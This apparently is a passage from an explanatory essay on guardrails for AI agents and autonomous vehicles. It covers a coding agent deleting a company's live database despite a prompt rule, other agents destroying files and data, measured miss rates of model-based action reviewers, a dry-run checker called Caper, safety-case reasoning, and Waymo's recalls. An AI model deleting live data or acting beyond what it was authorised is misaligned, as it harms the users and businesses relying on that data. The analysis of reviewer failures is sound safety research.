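| 48-hour delay before deletion | Absent from the API, present in Railway's dashboard | The deletion took effect at once |
| Rule against destructive actions | Only an instruction in the prompt | The agent deleted the volume anyway |
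| Separate test environment | Present, but the token worked outside it | A task in the test environment destroyed live data |
| Volume backups | Shared a cause with the data they protected | The same request made both unavailable |
| Railway's offsite disaster backups | Independent of the volume | They survived |

Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but none limited to one kind of operation. A token for managing the live system's web addresses would presumably have needed access to the live environment, so it could still have deleted the live volume.

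Even as an instruction, the written rule was too narrow. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git is a tool for tracking versions of code), but a request to delete a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour.

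PocketOS got its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab says the request had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway's statements don't make clear which copy it used. Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay came from reaching someone who could restore the data. The backup was of little use to the rental businesses on Saturday morning because they couldn't access it.

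Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. Railway delayed the deletion of backups too. With these changes, Crane could have undone the agent's request himself.

### Copies the agent could not reach

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Dropbox normally copies deletions too, so the synchronised copies alone wouldn't have helped. The files survived in Dropbox's version history, which Cross says Claude couldn't reach. Deleting a file on a computer doesn't erase that history, whereas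 one request removed both PocketOS's database and its access to the backups.

Other recoveries have been harder. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude Code destroyed the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and its database, which held years of course data, after a setup mistake on a new laptop. He needed help from Amazon's cloud support staff to restore the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Like any fallback, a backup needs regular testing, and the best test is to restore the data from it.

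### How often do model reviewers stop dangerous actions?

Since people tire of approving every command, the makers of coding agents now often use a second model to do it. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review, and sends riskier actions such as shell commands to the second model. According to Anthropic, a quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

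The results depend heavily on which actions the reviewer has to judge.

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic's own use | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Obviously dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

The top row covers only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The bottom row comes from a stress test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Some of the dangerous actions never reached the reviewer, probably because they were edits within the project. But even among the kinds of action that auto mode does review, it failed to stop 70% of the dangerous ones.

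In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Stating explicitly what the user has authorised seems to help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the reviewers in three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches, and found that they did better when given such a statement.

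Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer doesn't see the results of earlier commands either, so if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it sees, and Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with it. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, reports that the reviewer had a 90.3% success rate on tests in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer examines actions only when Codex asks to cross a boundary, so it wouldn't see a harmful change inside the sandbox.

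These reviewers do far better than Anthropic's paid testers, who rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's figures, using both the testers and the model would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers rejected just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed. That is 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the model blocked, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both.

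Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

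### Judging a command by its effects

A model that reads only the command can miss what the command will do, just as a person approving it can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, so in some projects it might remove the source code and its entire history.

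Their system, Caper, turns the dry run into a guardrail:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there and records which files change, which passwords the command reads and which connections it attempts.
3. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

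Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for also deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The table shows how the results changed with the information the reviewing model received.

| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | – |
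| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones when it saw their observed effects, but was cautious about both without them. Claude Code's auto mode let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced only its reviewer with Caper, this fell to 6.9%.

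It also matters who judges the effects. Another system left this to the agent, showing it a summary of its changes after each command and letting it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm.

On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper cut the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. Only 174 of these tasks involved ordinary mistakes by the agent. The rest had planted instructions or dangerous requests, so the result doesn't isolate accidental errors. The agent also safely completed fewer tasks, 48.6% compared with 57.4% before, mainly because it declined or paused more often.

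Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. In the PocketOS case, Caper's report could have shown the agent's command trying to contact Railway, but not what Railway would delete. Companies that provide such services can close this gap by offering dry runs or delayed deletion.

### The cost of checking

Guardrails written as ordinary code run much faster than those that use a model. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed several rule-based checks at around 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds each. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses a model, took 0.6 seconds per check, or about 2.5 seconds per task, 7% of the total time. Caper's reviewer typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and running the command in the sandbox added about half a second. The model's judgement accounted for almost all of the reviewer's time, since the same reviewer was no faster without the report of effects.

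Guardrails that interrupt useful work can do harm beyond wasting time. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports a model-based guardrail that preserved 90% of an agent's usefulness, with a safety rate of 73%.

A false alarm is much less disruptive for an agent than for a car. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and a reviewer stops 83% of those and blocks 0.4% of the rest. Only about one block in six would be justified, but most of the others do little harm, because Claude Code tells the agent why the action was blocked and lets it try a safer approach. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

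## How can anyone show that a guarded system is safe enough?

To argue that a guarded system is safe enough for a stated use, engineers usually write a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. They divide the overall claim into smaller ones until a test, a proof or a service record can support each. They also have to explain why the overall claim follows from the smaller ones.

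### A safety case for a model with a checker

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a university campus. A learned model steers it, and a simple checker stops it when a lidar detects something too close ahead. The overall claim is that, in daylight and dry weather, the robot drives into someone less than once in a million hours.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The model steers at a person at most once in 100 hours | 1,000 hours of supervised driving with four such errors |
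| 2. The checker misses at most 1 in 10,000 of those errors | A proof of the braking rule, and tests with injected errors |
| 3. The robot stops in time when the checker intervenes | Brake tests on every surface on the campus |
| 4. The robot runs only in daylight and dry weather | Tests of the light and rain sensors that keep it in its depot |
| 5. The other claims stay true over time | Repeated tests after each update, and a review of every incident |

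If claims 3 to 5 hold, the first two give a rate of 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one collision in a million hours. The argument depends most on claim 2, since the checker has to reduce the risk 10,000-fold. Claim 2 is also easy to support with the wrong evidence. Thousands of tests with cardboard boxes would show that the checker detects boxes, but the model may mostly miss people who are crouching or lying down, and the lidar's beams may pass over them too.

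### Injecting realistic errors

At one error in 100 hours, the model would take 3 million hours to make the 30,000 errors that the rule of three requires for claim 2. Testers therefore inject errors, which means that they make the model's output wrong on purpose and record whether the checker intervenes. Bansal and colleagues did this when they deleted obstacles from a driving system's output. A more realistic test might go as follows:

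1. Collect the model's real errors from driving logs, simulations and earlier versions.
2. Sort them into classes and estimate how common each class is.
3. Recreate each error together with its cause. For a missed person on the ground, put a dummy there, so that the checker's sensors face the same difficulty.
4. Record whether the checker intervened and whether the robot stopped in time.
5. Repeat the drives without the errors and count the false alarms.

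The following results are invented.

| Class of error | Share of real errors | Errors injected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person disappears for a few frames | 50% | 2,000 | 0 |
| Person appears too far away | 20% | 900 | 9 |
| Person on the ground goes undetected | 30% | 100 | 40 |

The checker missed 49 of 3,000 injected errors, or 1.6%. But the testers injected few errors of the kind it misses most often. When each kind is weighted by how often it occurs in practice, the miss rate is about 12%.

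The model may also make errors of kinds nobody has collected yet. Even if the last 50 real errors all belonged to known classes, new classes could still make up as much as 6% of errors by the rule of three, and the checker might miss all of those. So although injection is good at revealing a weak checker, it can't by itself support a claim as strong as 1 in 10,000.

Simulation time is another limit. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied neural networks that keep a taxiing drone on the runway centreline. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so 30,000 runs would take one simulator two months. They instead used a statistical model to choose each new test, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

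Two networks tested in the same study made different position errors, and one network's errors were sometimes large, but the aircraft taxied satisfactorily with either because its controller tolerated the errors. Tests of the whole system can therefore give a better result than tests of the model alone. However, one training set in the study covered normal runs along the runway but none in which the aircraft joined the runway partway along, so good results on similar data would be little evidence of performance in that case.

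### A checker that might be perfect

A proof can cover errors that nobody has collected. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, worked out how much an engineer can claim on this basis. They considered a complex component that sometimes fails and a checker so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service. Their result is

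P(system fails) ≤ P(model fails) × P(checker is imperfect)

The first factor is the model's failure rate per output, and the second is the probability that the checker contains any fault that could ever matter. If the model errs once in 10,000 outputs and the engineers are 99% sure that the checker is perfect, the system fails at most once in a million outputs.

The system fails only if the model and the checker both fail, so with a perfect checker it never fails. In the 1% of cases in which the checker is imperfect, the worst possibility is that the checker fails every time the model does, which would make the system's failure rate equal to the model's.

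Multiplying is valid here, unlike with two failure rates, because whether the checker has a fault doesn't depend on the input, and the argument already assumes the worst about an imperfect checker.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- **The rule covers the hazard.** The RSS distance rule, for example, doesn't cover closed lanes.
- **The checker's inputs are correct.** If the checker relies on learned perception, it is almost certainly imperfect, so the second factor is close to 1 and the bound is no better than the model's own failure rate.
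- **The fallback works.** The formula counts an error as harmless once the checker has caught it.
- **The model's failure rate comes from realistic conditions.** A rate measured in summer may be too low for winter.
- **Doubts about the two parts are separate.** One misunderstanding about how people use the road could make the model worse than its tests suggest and the checker imperfect as well.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with the last problem by adding a third estimate, the probability C that both parts are bad for a shared reason. They assume the worst about both parts in that case, so the bound becomes C plus (1 − C) times the original product. If C is only 1 in 100,000, the bound in the example rises from 1 in a million to 11 in a million.

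The 99% is also hard to justify. To support the figure from experience alone, a company would need a record of about 300 similar checkers, none ever found faulty, by the rule of three. In practice the figure comes largely from judgement about the proof and the specification. A checker's simplicity isn't enough to justify it, since the RSS distance formula fits on one line and still had a flaw.

Littlewood and Rushby also extended the analysis to accidents that a checker's false alarms cause.

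### What the standards ask for

Standards for learned components differ mainly in how much they rely on guardrails and how much on evidence about the model.

| Document | Status | Role of guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | Full international standard since 2022 | One way to reduce harm from a system that works as built but misjudges a situation |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Provisional specification, published in December 2024 | Monitors and redundancy support an argument that also covers training data |
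| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Voluntary standard, third edition 2023 | Developer's choice, but the safety case must justify it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, for any industry | Advisory report, published in 2024. Its planned successor, TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025 | Conventional supervision or backup for AI that engineers can't fully verify. The successor is meant to add requirements |
| Guidance from EASA, the European aviation agency | First issued in 2021 and extended in 2024. EASA put proposed rules out for consultation in November 2025 | Extra protection where evidence about the model falls short |

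The EASA approach starts with evidence about the model. He and Schumann list objectives from the 2021 guidance, under which a company should give measurable guarantees of how well its model handles new data. The company then determines whether this evidence is sufficient and, if not, adds measures to reduce the risk. ASTM F3269, an American aviation standard, instead treats the AI's output as untrustworthy and relies on runtime assurance.

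The delivery robot's makers could satisfy the American approach with a strong checker and a poor model, as long as stopping was safe. Under EASA's approach, they would also have to explain what they knew about the model. Either design could meet UL 4600, which the National Academies describe as requiring developers to maintain an up-to-date safety case with evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. Under ISO 21448, they could also avoid some hazards altogether, for instance by keeping the robot off roads.

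None of the three road-vehicle documents in the table sets a maximum share of errors a guardrail may miss, so developers have to choose a target and defend it. ISO/PAS 8800 is temporary, because ISO normally reviews such specifications after three years and limits their life to six.

A safety case can also go out of date while the system is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalculating the risk continuously. In a simulated convoy of vehicles, a probability model combines the recognised speed sign with the distance to the vehicle in front, sensor quality and the result of an OOD monitor. If the monitor rejects the camera image, the vehicle falls back to a simpler cruise control. This could catch changes in conditions that the original safety case didn't allow for, though OOD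 monitors have their usual limits.

### Waymo's crash record

Service records show how well the model, its guardrails and its fallbacks work together under real conditions. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) notes that in December 2025 the company reported twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, but the independent study of 50 million miles also found a large reduction in crashes.

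A common objection to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic brakes. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, credits the company's cars with reducing crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The average is still a reasonable comparison for judging whether robotaxis make the roads safer, because robotaxis replace bad drivers as well as good ones.

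A second weakness is that the record combines many software versions and kinds of road. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school-bus defect arrived with a software release that August, so none of those miles could have revealed it. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025. Earlier miles therefore provide little evidence about how the system handles closed freeway lanes.

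Some critics think crash rates are too narrow a measure of safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the definition of safety should include obeying legal and ethical constraints.

### The school-bus fix

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and past the extended stop arm.

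NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how such errors arose. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Neither the feature nor the change was unreasonable, but together they sometimes made the software treat a car that had safely stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and drive it on to clear the way.

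Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the defect. NHTSA reported in October that Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week. At that rate, 12 citations in the nine weeks from mid-September is about one per 1.5 million miles.

Citations undercount violations. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars, according to a regulator's email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

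The evidence on the fix is mixed. The Robot Report says that five of the Austin violations came after Waymo told the district it had updated the software, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (a formal review of whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and the total number of incidents is not public.

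The fix could have helped even if most of the incidents happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose 40 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 60 in the next 36 school weeks. The weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%, even as the fleet grew. But that would still be well short of the fix's purpose, which was to make the cars stay stopped.

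The later incidents may also have different causes. In the January 2026 case in Austin, the car stopped correctly, but a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. Even if Waymo's update had fixed the original software fault, it might not have prevented that error. A safety case should therefore make its claim about the hazard (a car passing a loading school bus), not just about one of its causes.

### Closed lanes, twice

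Waymo issued the June 2026 recall after its driverless cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. Every car had the new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA, but cars began entering the zones again in the autumn. On 6 November, Waymo released another update meant to reduce how often the cars encounter closed lanes. Wilkins reports that three cars drove into a coned-off lane a few days later. Waymo has stopped offering freeway trips while it works on a permanent fix.

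California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the department noted that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo must show that its next corrections work before the department lifts the ban.

Road driving alone could take years to show that a guarded system is safe enough. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days up to 9 November, about once every 3.6 days. If the entries were independent, 11 days without one at the same daily mileage would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a 100-fold drop would take about three years without one. Several cars have made the same error on the same day, so the entries are not independent and the test would need to be even longer. Waymo could instead recreate known closures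 in simulation and on test tracks, but this would have the usual limits of tests that inject errors.

### Can a good average offset a recognisable error?

The case for judging the whole record is that people still need to travel when robotaxis stop. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and robotaxis have one, which is 95% fewer. Pausing robotaxis at school times would then cause about 1.9 extra serious crashes if human drivers took over 10 million miles. Human drivers also pass school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January case, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall.

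The pause would still be worthwhile if the error caused more harm than that. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, 100 million miles would bring about 67 violations, so the pause would break even if about 3% of them led to a serious crash. The 19 Austin violations without a collision are too few to show whether the rate is that high, because by themselves they are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 15%. The 24 freeway entries reported in the two recalls also involved no collisions, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 12%.

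Critics also object to who bears the risk. Children and road workers may gain little from safer taxi rides, and they can't choose to avoid a car that fails to stop. A defect in Waymo's software also affects thousands of cars until an update removes it, whereas a careless driver is one person, whom police can cite.

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited the pedestrian figures but said that high standards meant recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better. The company doesn't openly argue that its average safety record makes these errors acceptable. The practical disagreement was over whether the cars should keep driving while the fix was unproven.

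In a safety case, this is a disagreement about what the overall claim should be. Waymo's record, despite the recalls, supports the claim that robotaxis cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers. If the safety case also claims that the cars stop for school buses and stay out of lanes where people are working, each new violation is evidence against that claim, and a low crash rate elsewhere doesn't offset it.

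The second version is more demanding, but it lets a regulator restrict only the driving for which the evidence is weak, without shutting down the whole service. For example, California barred Waymo from freeways and let it continue on ordinary streets, which limits the exposure of road workers while keeping most of whatever safety benefit the cars provide.
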